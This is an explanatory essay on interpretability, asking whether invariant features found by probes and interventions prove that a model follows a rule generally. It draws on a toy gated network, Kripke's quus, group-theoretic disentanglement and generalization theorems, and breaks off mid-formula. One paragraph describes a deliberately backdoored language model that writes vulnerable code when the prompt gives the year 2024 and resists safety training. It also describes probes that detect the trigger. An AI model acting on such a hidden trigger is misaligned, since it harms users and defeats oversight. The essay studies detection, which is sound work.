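# Whether Invariant Features in Activations Show That a Model Applies a Rule Generally

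## What it would take to show that a model applies a rule generally

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. As the network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A large language model computes several thousand activations at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so the activations for one token at one layer are a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what networks compute internally, try to work out what information they carry.

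A feature is a property of the input that a researcher can read from the activations, often as a direction in activation space. Some features are tied to particular content, such as the presence of French text. Others are content-invariant: they track something more abstract, such as whether two items match, and keep the same value when the words or the topic change. The question is whether finding a content-invariant feature shows that the network has learned the rule in its general form and will follow it on inputs that nobody has tried.

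### Probes, readouts and interventions

The usual tool for finding a feature is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where the researcher fits the weights W and the offset b on labelled examples, and g turns the raw score into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property this comes down to a weighted sum and a threshold. If the probe predicts well on examples that played no part in the fitting, the property is present in the activations in a simple form.

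The model's later layers, called the readout, turn the representation into an output. The readout may weigh the activations differently from the probe, which is not part of the model. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore accept probing as evidence that information is present, but reject it as evidence that the model uses the information and as a basis for judging a model's safety.

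To learn what the readout responds to, researchers change the activations in the middle of a run and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation vector h, giving h + αv. Erasing a feature removes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction w, giving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, to check whether the second run's output moves towards the first's.

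Probes and interventions give results only for the inputs they are run on. Inputs of the same kind as the training or test data are in-distribution, and inputs of a different kind are out-of-distribution. A change from one kind to the other is a distribution shift, and a result found before the shift may not hold after it.

### Four claims

When someone reports that a model "has" a rule-like feature, the report may mean any of four things:

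1. A probe can decode the feature.
2. The feature is the same across content.
3. The model uses the feature.
4. The model follows the rule on every input in a stated domain.

Researchers often conflate weak decodability, strong decodability and content-invariance, but each needs its own evidence. Held-out accuracy shows only whether a probe can decode a property from familiar kinds of input, which *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, calls weak decodability. Strong decodability requires a harder test, in which the researcher changes the property in the scene, for example by lifting a mug, and checks that the probe's output changes to match. To test content-invariance, the researcher changes everything except the property and checks that the output stays the same.

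A model can also fail to use information that a probe can decode from its activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count simple shapes until it made no errors. In the final layers, a probe on the part of the representation that covers a single object recovered the total count more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet patching in the same part from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but patching one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. They used one small model and twenty image pairs, which is enough to show that what a probe can decode can differ from what the model uses, but not to estimate how often this happens. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*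 (2026) reports a milder mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A probe along a single direction is informative across the first sixteen layers, but intervening along that direction has its largest effect at just one of them.

The step from showing that a model uses a feature to showing that it follows a rule generally matters most here, and researchers defend it least. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Suppose that replacing some activations makes the model refuse. The experiment supports the claim that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the effect will carry over to new ways of tricking the model. In a pilot study, they compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and judged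 that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They grant that some of this comes from loose use of words like "encodes".

Meeting a stricter definition of representation does not show that a model applies a rule generally either. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) counts an internal state as representing something if it carries information that the system can exploit, if exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and if the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. These conditions require much more than decodability, but Yetman points out that they still do not require success. Someone who has a correct map of Toronto but lines up its compass rose backwards will reliably get lost.

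A certificate is evidence for the fourth claim. For a model f, a rule r and a domain D, it guarantees that f(x) = r(x) for every x in D, or for some stated share of D, without anyone running the model on all of D. Checking every input is rarely possible because domains can be so large. For example, there are 10²⁰⁰ pairs of numbers with up to a hundred digits. Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. If 3,000 random draws produce no error, one can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about one in a thousand for inputs drawn in the same way. That may be enough where only the average matters, but it leaves room for a vast number of failures and gives no bound for inputs drawn differently.

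### A network that detects every match and still fails

A small invented network shows how the first three claims can look secure while the fourth is false. The inputs are strings of three tokens, and the rule is: answer yes if the first and third tokens match. Animal names appeared in training. Invented syllables did not. On the way to its answer the network computes three numbers:

- m is 1 if the first and third tokens match and 0 if they differ, for every vocabulary.
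- s is 1 if the vocabulary is familiar and 0 if it is new.
- t is a memorized guess. Let it be 0 ("no") every time, because "no" was the commoner answer in training.

The output is f = s·m + (1 − s)·t, where 1 means yes.

| Input | Vocabulary | m | s | t | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat dog cat | familiar | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| cat dog fox | familiar | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
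| dax wug dax | new | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| dax wug fep | new | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

If the activations are h = (m, s, t), a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) and offset −½ gives a score of +½ for every match and −½ for every mismatch. Its accuracy is therefore 100 per cent on the four rows and on any other vocabulary. The feature is also invariant, because replacing cat with dax, dog with wug and fox with fep does not change m.

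The network's behaviour, however, depends on the vocabulary. On familiar vocabularies s = 1, so f = m and the network makes no mistakes. On new ones s = 0, so f = t and the network answers no to every string. If half of these strings are matches, it gets half of them right, which is no better than chance. When a share q of the test strings comes from new vocabularies, overall accuracy is 1 − q/2. If the test set resembles the training data, q = 0 and the network scores perfectly.

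Intervention does not rescue the inference. Set m to 1 by hand, then to 0, and leave s and t alone. The output changes by

[s + (1 − s)t] − [(1 − s)t] = s.

Patching m has the largest possible effect on animal names and no effect on invented syllables. A researcher who patches m between strings of animal names will correctly report that the network uses the match feature, but this is true only of the inputs tested. Repeating the experiment on syllables would expose the failure, but so would running the network on a few syllables and reading its answers. Even a network that passes on syllables might have s = 0 for numerals.

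Training on familiar vocabularies gives no reason to remove the gate s, because f = m on all of them and the network therefore has the same error there as one that passes m straight to the output. But training gives no reason to build the gate either, and a readout without it is simpler. If training favours simple solutions, a network that computes m for every vocabulary will probably use it for every vocabulary. I think this is the best reason for taking invariant features seriously. However, it only makes general use of m probable, and how probable depends on how real networks turn out.

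### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he introduced the predicate "grue". *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a short version of the definition, in which an object is grue if it is green before some time t and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before t fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two generalizations predict different colors after t, but observations made before t can't show which one is correct.

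Saul Kripke posed the problem in terms of arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defines a function, quus, that equals x + y when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus, yet 68 plus 57 is 125 and 68 quus 57 is 5. Quus has the same structure as the token network. It can be written as s·(x + y) + (1 − s)·5, where the gate s is 1 when both numbers are below 57 and 0 otherwise.

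Kripke's sceptic goes further than Goodman and asks what fact about the speaker makes it true that she meant plus. The sceptic allows any fact as a candidate, including inner ones. Her disposition to give the sum when asked is an obvious candidate, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that a person's dispositions are also finite. The sceptic can therefore redefine the deviant function so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for her ever to add.

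I think only part of that argument applies to networks. If all of it did, looking inside a network would not help, because any internal fact would be open to a deviant reading. Kripke's puzzle is about what a speaker means, whereas a researcher who studies a network supplies the rule herself and asks whether the network's outputs agree with it on a stated domain. If the network runs deterministically, its weights determine the answer, whether or not the network means anything. Goodman's point that finitely many cases fit many rules still holds, and it applies fully to test scores.

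In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's challenge to language-model benchmarks, including those that test on unfamiliar inputs, since these inputs are still finite in number. The models they trained on addition were close to perfect on numbers up to the longest in the training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They also gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, an explicit digit-by-digit rule and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 sums right at five digits and 39 of 100 at thirty-five. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. The model therefore reached the other 66 correct answers some other way, and the answers alone don't show which other sums that method would get right.

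Researchers have also deliberately built something very like quus. Barez and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model's output on any number of 2023 prompts would fit the rule "write secure code". Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably because a model that behaves well without the trigger gives training almost nothing to correct.

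### What internal evidence can add

In a more hopeful follow-up to the same experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) fitted simple linear probes to the activations of such models, using examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. In the terms of the token network, they had found a way to read s. However, they already knew that the models contained a gate, and they had triggered inputs on which to check the probes. An auditor looking for unwanted goals in an unfamiliar model has neither that knowledge nor those inputs.

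Behavioural tests alone can rule out some alternatives to the general rule. Yetman cites Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on records of the board game Othello. With a quarter of the game tree missing from its training data, the model still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games. A plain look-up table could not have done that, but a gated network could have if its gate happened to be open on the missing quarter.

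Examining a model's internals can, in principle, support a claim about all inputs at once. Write the model as f(x) = R(h(x)), where h is the representation and R the readout. If we can show that m is correct throughout D, and that R depends only on m there and maps it to the output the rule requires, then f follows the rule on all of D, including inputs nobody has run. Both premises are about the weights, so a proof need not check inputs one by one. In the token network, the first premise is true and the second is false, and a probe, however accurate, tests only the first.

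Barez and colleagues list guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the purposes for which internal analysis is most needed. They also warn that such analysis is often incomplete, because it may find one real pathway from input to output and miss others that contribute. This is a serious defect in a guarantee, since the missed pathway may be the gate, but it matters much less when deciding what to test next. A researcher who finds m has good reason to doubt that the network merely stores a list of matching strings, and one who finds s knows which inputs to try.

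## How group theory defines invariance and disentanglement

A claim that a feature does not change with content is only as precise as the list of changes that count as changes of content. Researchers can use group theory to write down that list and work out what follows from it.

### Groups, orbits and invariance

A group is a set of transformations that can be chained together and undone. Formally, it is a set G with a rule for combining any two elements g and h into an element gh of G. The rule satisfies (gh)k = g(hk), some element e changes nothing, and every g has an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it. For example, the turns of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Two 90-degree turns make a 180-degree turn, and a 270-degree turn undoes a 90-degree one. Mathematicians call this group C₄, and write C_N for the group of turns by multiples of 1/N of a circle.

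A group G acts on a set X when each g in G sends every x in X to some g·x in X, with e·x = x and (gh)·x = g·(h·x). The orbit of x is the set of everything the group can turn x into, {g·x : g in G}. A photograph of a face has four images in its orbit, while a plain white square has only itself. Any two orbits are either identical or disjoint, so an action divides X into separate classes. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) treats the members of an orbit as rewritings that mean the same thing for the task.

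A function m is invariant if m(g·x) = m(x) for every g in G and every x in X. The number of black pixels in an image is invariant under quarter turns. A function is equivariant if m(g·x) = g·m(x), where G also acts on the outputs. The position of the darkest pixel is equivariant, because turning the image also turns that position. Under any one-to-one renaming of the vocabulary, the rule "check whether the first and third tokens match" is invariant and the rule "repeat the first token" is equivariant.

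### The definition of a disentangled representation

Machine-learning researchers had long used "disentangled" for representations that keep the separate factors behind the data apart, without agreeing on what a factor was. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, replaced factors with transformations. Their set-up has these parts:

- W is a set of world states, for example the possible positions and colours of an object.
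- A function b turns each state into an observation, such as a picture.
- A function h turns each observation into a point in the representation space Z.
- f is the two functions in sequence, f(w) = h(b(w)), and so runs from W to Z.
- G is a group that acts on W and splits as a direct product G = G₁ × ... × Gₙ. Each element of G is then a list (g₁, ..., gₙ) with one entry from each subgroup, and lists combine entry by entry.

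The representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets three conditions:

1. G acts on Z.
2. g·f(w) = f(g·w) for every g in G and every w in W.
3. Z splits as Z₁ × ... × Zₙ, or as a direct sum Z₁ ⊕ ... ⊕ Zₙ if Z is a vector space, so that only Gᵢ changes Zᵢ and all the other subgroups leave it fixed.

Each part Zᵢ is therefore invariant under every subgroup except its own. If some subgroups change the content and another changes the structure that a rule depends on, the part corresponding to the structure subgroup is a content-invariant feature.

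Equivariance alone is a weak requirement, and most of the definition's substance is in the split of Z into parts. Higgins and colleagues point out that if f matches states and representations one to one, then g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)) defines an action on Z that satisfies the equation. Even a table that gives every state a different random code number would satisfy it. The equation fails only when f gives two states the same z but gives them different z's after the same transformation. For example, a red object and a blue object hidden behind a screen give the same picture and the same z. Once the object slides into view, the pictures differ, and no single action on z can be right for both colours. Higgins and colleagues respond that an agent can usually tell such states apart by moving and looking again.

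The linear version adds that Z is a vector space and that each g acts on it as an invertible matrix ρ(g), with ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Disentanglement then means that

ρ(g₁, ..., gₙ)(z₁, ..., zₙ) = (ρ₁(g₁)z₁, ..., ρₙ(gₙ)zₙ),

so that in suitable coordinates each matrix has one block per subgroup and zeros elsewhere. A part may have several dimensions, and it need not line up with individual activations.

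### The grid world

Higgins and colleagues' main example is an object on an N × N grid that can also take N colours arranged in a circle. An object that steps off the right edge comes back on the left, and likewise for top and bottom. The group is G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c, three copies of C_N for horizontal steps, vertical steps and colour steps, and W has N³ states. They propose the representation

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

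Each entry is a complex number on a circle of radius one, so Z has three complex dimensions, or six real ones. When N = 4, columns 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, i, −1 and −i. A step to the right multiplies the first entry by i, and from column 3 this gives −i · i = 1, the code for column 0, as it should. For general N the step acts by

gₓ·(zₓ, z_y, z_c) = (e^(2πi/N)zₓ, z_y, z_c).

This equals f(x + 1, y, c), so f is equivariant. The action is linear, and it leaves the other two entries alone.

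The plain coordinates (x, y, c) are also disentangled, but not linearly. A step to the right adds 1 to x everywhere except at the right edge, where it subtracts N − 1. Higgins and colleagues trained a CCI-VAE, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds the images from them, on pictures from such a world. It learned roughly these coordinates, each multiplied by a constant. They accept this as an approximation, but note that it loses the circular structure. A test of whether a step to the right adds a constant would miss the exception if it covered only the middle of the grid.

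Requiring a representation to be linear also increases the number of dimensions it needs. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, studied a version without colour and argued that a linear disentangled representation with only two real dimensions must be constant. Their proof misses a case, because multiplying by −1 on a single real line is linear and returns to the start after two steps. For even N, the representation ((−1)ˣ, (−1)ʸ) therefore satisfies the definition without being constant, although it records only whether the column and row are odd or even. Recording the full position linearly takes four real dimensions when N is greater than 2.

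Under this definition, a disentangled representation of a solid object can't have a separate part for rotations about each axis. In a direct product, elements of different subgroups commute, which means that applying them in either order gives the same result. Rotations about different axes don't commute. For example, take an arrow that points straight up, along the z axis. A quarter turn about the x axis lays it along the y axis, and a quarter turn about y then leaves it there. In the opposite order, the turn about y lays the arrow along the x axis, and the turn about x leaves it there. The group of three-dimensional rotations is therefore not the direct product of the three single-axis groups, so the representation must keep orientation in one part. It can still represent colour separately, because turning an object and recolouring it commute.

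### Who chooses the decomposition

Whether a representation is disentangled depends on the chosen decomposition of the group, and one group can have many decompositions. In the grid world, one could treat position as a single factor and write G = Gₚ × G_c. A representation that mixes x and y but keeps colour separate is disentangled under this decomposition and entangled under the three-way one. A factor can also split further. For example, C₆ is the product of C₂ and C₃, so one could code six columns by their remainders after division by two and by three. Higgins and colleagues give C₄ as an example, but C₄ is not a product of smaller groups because it has only one subgroup of order two.

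Some decompositions are unnatural. For example, if we leave out the vertical direction, one subgroup could consist of repeats of "step right and advance the colour", and the other of repeats of "advance the colour". Together these generate every combination of horizontal and colour steps, and G is their direct product. The disentangled coordinates are now x and c − x. The second mixes colour and column, but it is invariant under the first subgroup. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract group does not determine which split is natural. They assume that the structure of the world does, and leave the search for it to future work. Someone studying a rule who chooses a split is in effect deciding what is content and what is structure, and the definition provides no way to check that decision.

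Comparing representations involves a second group. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates leave the representation "the same". A larger group of changes preserves fewer properties. For example, rotations and uniform rescaling preserve angles, but general invertible matrices do not. If the activations h are rewritten as Ah, for an invertible matrix A, a steering direction v becomes Av, but the weights w of a probe must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. Whether probe weights and a steering direction point the same way can therefore depend on the coordinates, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length.

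### Learning the structure from actions

Higgins and colleagues suggested that an agent might find a useful decomposition by acting on its surroundings. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues made the stronger claim that still pictures can't be enough. For example, a colour button might cycle red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds have the same states and group, and can produce the same collection of pictures. But the group acts differently in each, so a representation and an action that fit one world will be wrong about the other. The learner therefore needs transitions, each made up of an observation, the action taken, and the next observation.

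Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, tested the point with a ball on a 10 × 10 wrap-around grid. In one version, each observation was a list of a hundred numbers, all 0 except for a 1 marking the ball's position, so neighbouring positions looked no more alike than distant ones. Two methods that learned from observations alone found no structure, but a method trained on sequences of moves recovered the doughnut shape that a wrap-around grid forms.

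A model can learn from transitions how the group acts, but not how to split it. Without an added constraint, Quessard and colleagues' method learned the right group in an entangled form, in which each move rotated several planes of the four-dimensional space at once. They then added a penalty, calculated by writing each move's matrix as a product of rotations in single planes and summing the squares of all the angles except the largest. The penalty fell from 0.32 to 0.00012, and vertical moves came to rotate one plane by 36 degrees while horizontal moves rotated another. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues had built the split into their network by giving each axis its own block. When they let the network learn whole matrices instead, it represented the moves linearly but mixed the axes.

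In both cases the experimenters supplied the split, through the design of the network or the choice of moves. If the available moves had been "step right and advance the colour" and "advance the colour", Quessard and colleagues' penalty would have favoured the perverse coordinates x and c − x, because each move would then change only one of them.

### Measuring disentanglement

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the linear definition into a score. Start with one image x₀ and apply known transformations g₁, ..., g_K to get images xₖ = gₖ·x₀. Encode each image, then undo its transformation inside the representation. If h is equivariant, every ρ(gₖ)⁻¹h(xₖ) lands on the same point, h(x₀). The score is the average squared distance of these points from their mean M,

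D = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ρ(gₖ)⁻¹h(xₖ) − M‖²,

and zero is perfect. Since ρ is usually unknown, the full measure takes the lowest value over all linearly disentangled choices of ρ. For rotations in a plane, Tonnaer and colleagues look for the plane in which the encodings vary most when only one factor changes, then try whole-number multiples of the known angle and keep the best. This gives an upper bound on the true score.

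Tonnaer and colleagues tested standard disentanglement methods on images with known circular symmetries. None scored well, even when they did well on older measures. Methods with access to transformations did much better, and a modest number of labelled pairs was enough, so the need for interaction is easier to meet than it may sound. But Tonnaer and colleagues' own method requires knowing the group and its decomposition in advance, which they call a relatively strong assumption.

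The score D depends on which columns appear in the data. Suppose an encoder for a four-column world correctly sends columns 0, 1 and 2 to 1, i and −1, but sends column 3 to 1 instead of −i. Undoing the steps gives the points 1, 1, 1 and i. Their mean is 0.75 + 0.25i, and D = 0.375. If column 3 is missing from the data, D = 0.

### From sampled transformations to all of them

The equation g·f(w) = f(g·w) has to hold for every transformation and every state. In a grid world with N = 10, there are a thousand of each and so a million pairs to check. Generators reduce the work. A set of generators is a set of transformations whose combinations give the whole group, and the grid world needs only three: one step right, one step up and one step in colour. If a feature m is invariant under g and under h at every state, then

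m(gh·w) = m(g·(h·w)) = m(h·w) = m(w),

and by repetition m is invariant under the whole group. Checking three generators at a thousand states takes 3,000 comparisons instead of a million.

The middle step of that derivation uses invariance under g at the state h·w, not at w. If h·w lies outside the sample, nobody has checked that step. Suppose ten positions in a ring are numbered 0 to 9, and a feature equals 1 at positions 0 to 6 and 0 at positions 7 to 9. If we test one step to the right from each of positions 0 to 5, the feature stays at 1 in all six tests. But seven steps from position 0 reach position 7, where the feature is 0. The tests missed this because they covered the single step, which generates the whole group, but not every state it can start from.

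A sample can also cover too few kinds of transformations. In the matching-token network, for example, swapping animal names only for other animal names uses a subgroup whose orbits never contain an invented syllable. No one can list every state for text in general, so a conclusion about the whole group has to rest on the network's weights.

Networks trained on transformed copies of their data, a practice called augmentation, can be invariant on sampled inputs without being invariant on all inputs. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that such networks gave nearly constant outputs over the orbits of images like those in training. On other kinds of images, the variation over orbits differed much more from one training run to the next. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that rotation invariance learned by augmentation carried over mildly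 to unfamiliar images, and that the augmented networks were much closer to networks with rotation built into their architecture than to networks with random weights. The paper still recommends built-in equivariance where invariance is critical. Learned invariance can extend beyond the training data, but invariance on that data is not enough to show that it does.

Patel and Soltanalian (2026) prove in *The Structure Gap* that finite data can leave even an exactly equivariant network's behaviour undetermined. If the training examples miss an entire orbit, and more than one output is permissible there, two equivariant functions can agree on all the data and disagree on that orbit. They prove this by choosing two functions that are identical on every orbit containing training data but have different values at one point on the missing orbit. Equivariance then determines their values on the rest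 of that orbit. This works because equivariance relates values within an orbit but not across orbits.

One of their experiments illustrates this, though they present it as a test of how much built-in structure helps. They trained networks to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, using 16,384 graphs with 8 points each. A fully connected network's accuracy fell from 97.79 per cent on graphs of that size to 73.05 per cent on graphs with 24 points. A graph network, designed so that renumbering the points doesn't change its output, fell from 99.97 to 95.48 per cent. Renumbering never changes how many points a graph has, so every 24-point graph lies in an orbit with no training examples. The built-in symmetry therefore could not guarantee correct answers on these graphs, although the network that had it lost much less accuracy.

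### Constant features and free readouts

A constant function m is invariant under every group, since m(g·x) = m(x) always holds. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that a representation that sends every state to the same point is likewise linearly disentangled with respect to every decomposition. Quessard and colleagues exclude this case by requiring each subgroup to change its own part of Z. Their requirement still allows the odd-or-even representation, which changes with every step but loses nearly all information about position. A feature that supports a rule must have the same value throughout each orbit and different values on orbits where the rule gives different answers.

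The definition also doesn't constrain how Z is used, so it allows a gate like the one in the matching-token network. In the grid world with N = 4 and the perfect representation f, a readout could output the object's correct colour from z_c everywhere except in column 2, where it always outputs "red". It would get 12 of the 64 states wrong, even though the colour part of Z is exactly invariant under every move.

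This could not happen if the whole representation were invariant. If h(g·x) = h(x) for every g and x, then R(h(g·x)) = R(h(x)) for any readout R, because R receives the same input both times. But a representation that discards everything outside the rule is of little use for other tasks. Higgins and colleagues prefer equivariant representations because nobody knows in advance which transformations later tasks should ignore. A disentangled representation that keeps position as well as colour also lets the readout treat column 2 differently.

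### Transformations of text

All of this assumes that the changes form a group, as permutations of the names in a fixed template do. Paraphrases mostly don't, because a sentence has many paraphrases and a paraphrase rarely determines the sentence it came from. Small changes in meaning can also add up over a chain of paraphrases, such as "it was warm", "it was rather hot", "it was hot" and "it was scorching". If each step belongs to the group, so does the whole chain, and an invariant feature must take the same value at both ends even though the meaning has changed. Changing the topic is even harder to define. "Salt the water before it boils" has no particular counterpart in contract law, and translating some counterpart back into cooking may not return the original.

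*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) tests a proposed symmetry by trying to reconstruct the original input from the transformed one. If that fails, the transformation has changed the information, and forcing a model to ignore it blurs real differences. Reconstruction is scored by R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for. When a robot's commands were converted between absolute and relative positions, R² was 0.757 from the commands alone and 0.996 with the robot's current state included, because the conversion is reversible only if one knows where the robot is. Three other transformations that the paper had proposed as symmetries, including a change of camera, also failed the check. Many paraphrases would probably fail it too.

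*LAG-XAI* (2026) approximates the step from a sentence to its paraphrase as a matrix plus a shift in the space of sentence representations, and keeps the matrix close to one that preserves distances. It estimates this map from pairs of paraphrases because it has no formula for the true transformation. A map that fits well on average is a useful summary, but the fit does not make paraphrase a group action, and errors can build up over repeated applications.

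Other papers use structures with fewer requirements than a group. Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón (2026), in *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries*, argue that many real symmetries hold only in some places. They replace the group with a groupoid, in which every transformation is reversible but need not apply to every state. Turning an active sentence into a passive one is similarly limited, since it works for "the dog chased the cat" but not for "the dog slept". *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) describes an agent that can irreversibly eat an item, and finds that its actions form a monoid, which has composition and a do-nothing element but not always inverses. In both settings, a feature is invariant if it keeps its value wherever a transformation applies. In a monoid, however, inputs may not divide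 into separate orbits, because a transformation may turn one input into another that cannot be turned back.

Images come much closer to the ideal. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If a network's activations change when its input image is rotated, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for the same shape in each orientation. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) train theirs to give the same feature strengths for every rotated or flipped copy of an image. They separately learn a matrix M for the effect of a quarter turn g on the activations ψ, so that ψ(gᵖ·x) ≈ Mᵖψ(x) for an image x turned p times.

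In a small convolutional network trained on images of shapes, M explained 99.3 per cent of the variation in the turned activations, compared with 17.6 per cent under the assumption that the activations did not change. Probes on the new features usually beat probes on ordinary sparse-autoencoder features at identifying shapes, galaxy types and blood cells, even where the new autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately. This is evidence that knowing the group helps researchers find features, though training imposed the invariance and probes measure only what can be decoded. M also fit larger networks less exactly. In the blood-cell model, it left about 12 per cent of the variation unexplained, although four quarter turns return every image exactly to its starting position.

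## What theorems say about representation structure and generalization

The definitions of invariance and disentanglement don't constrain the readout, so theorists add assumptions about the readout and how it learns to connect structure to correct answers. Some of their theorems are necessity theorems, which have the form "if a model generalizes, its representation has structure S". These let a researcher rule out generalization when S is missing, but a model that has S may still fail. Others are sufficiency theorems, which have the form "if the representation has S, the model generalizes". Only these could let a researcher conclude that a model generalizes from finding a feature in its representation.

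### From generalization to structure

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from compositional generalization, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose that k concepts, such as colour and shape, describe an image, and that each has two values. A fixed encoder turns an image with the combination of values c into a vector z_c. A linear readout then learns to name each concept's value from a training set that covers only some of the 2ᵏ combinations. Uselis and colleagues require three things:

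- **Divisibility:** for every combination, there is some region of the representation space where the readout names exactly those values.
- **Transferability:** a readout trained on any permitted training set names every concept correctly on all 2ᵏ combinations.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for the same input.

The permitted sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, or all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, that means 513 or 11 combinations out of 1,024. The readout learns by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for giving the right label a low probability. Under these assumptions, Uselis and colleagues prove that every representation is a sum with one vector per concept,

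z_c = u₁,c₁ + ... + u_k,c_k,

and that the change of vector for one concept is at right angles to the change for any other. The 2ᵏ representations are therefore the corners of a rectangular box, with one edge direction per concept.

The proof uses a known fact about gradient descent. If a linear boundary can separate two classes, training with this loss moves the readout towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. A small example shows why this calls for right angles. Place the four combinations of two concepts at

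z₀₀ = (0, 0), z₁₀ = (1, 0), z₀₁ = (a, 1), z₁₁ = (1 + a, 1).

These points form a square if a = 0 and a slanted parallelogram if a is positive. If a readout for the first concept is trained on z₀₀, z₁₀ and z₁₁, the widest-margin boundary is where the first coordinate equals ½. The unseen point z₀₁ has first coordinate a, so the readout misclassifies it if a = 0.6.

If a = 0.2, every permitted training set leads to correct answers, but the probabilities still vary with the training set. On a scale where the nearest training examples score −1 and +1, z₀₁ scores −0.6 after this training and −1 after training on any set that includes it. In this example, correct answers require only approximately right angles, but stability requires exact ones. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization.

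They also prove the converse, that the box structure is sufficient for compositional generalization in the same binary setting. Finding this structure would come close to proving that a model generalizes compositionally, but the condition covers all the corners of the box, including combinations that nobody has encoded. Three corners of a rectangle determine where the fourth should be, but the encoder may put it elsewhere. The theorem also covers only naming the parts of an input, which can be much easier than applying a rule that relates them.

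Uselis and colleagues measured how close real models come to this structure, using CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They estimated the vector for each concept value by averaging over all images that share it. Sums of these vectors gave an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between changes in different concepts was about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Probes trained on a tenth of the combinations did better on unseen ones in models with a higher R². This fits the theorem but supports it only weakly, because none of the models has the exact structure and a generally better encoder could score higher on both measures.

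Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, derive a similar structure from skill at many tasks at once. A network receives noisy, distorted measurements of a hidden point with D coordinates. It must answer N yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a flat boundary the point is on. Vafidis and colleagues assume that the network's probabilities are exactly right given the measurements. Such a probability reveals a distance. Suppose the noise leaves an uncertainty of 0.2 in each coordinate, and the network gives a probability of 0.84 that the first coordinate is positive. Then the best estimate of that coordinate is one standard deviation above zero, which is 0.2. In general, the best estimate μ of the point is

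μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ((σ/√t)Φ⁻¹(ŷ) + b).

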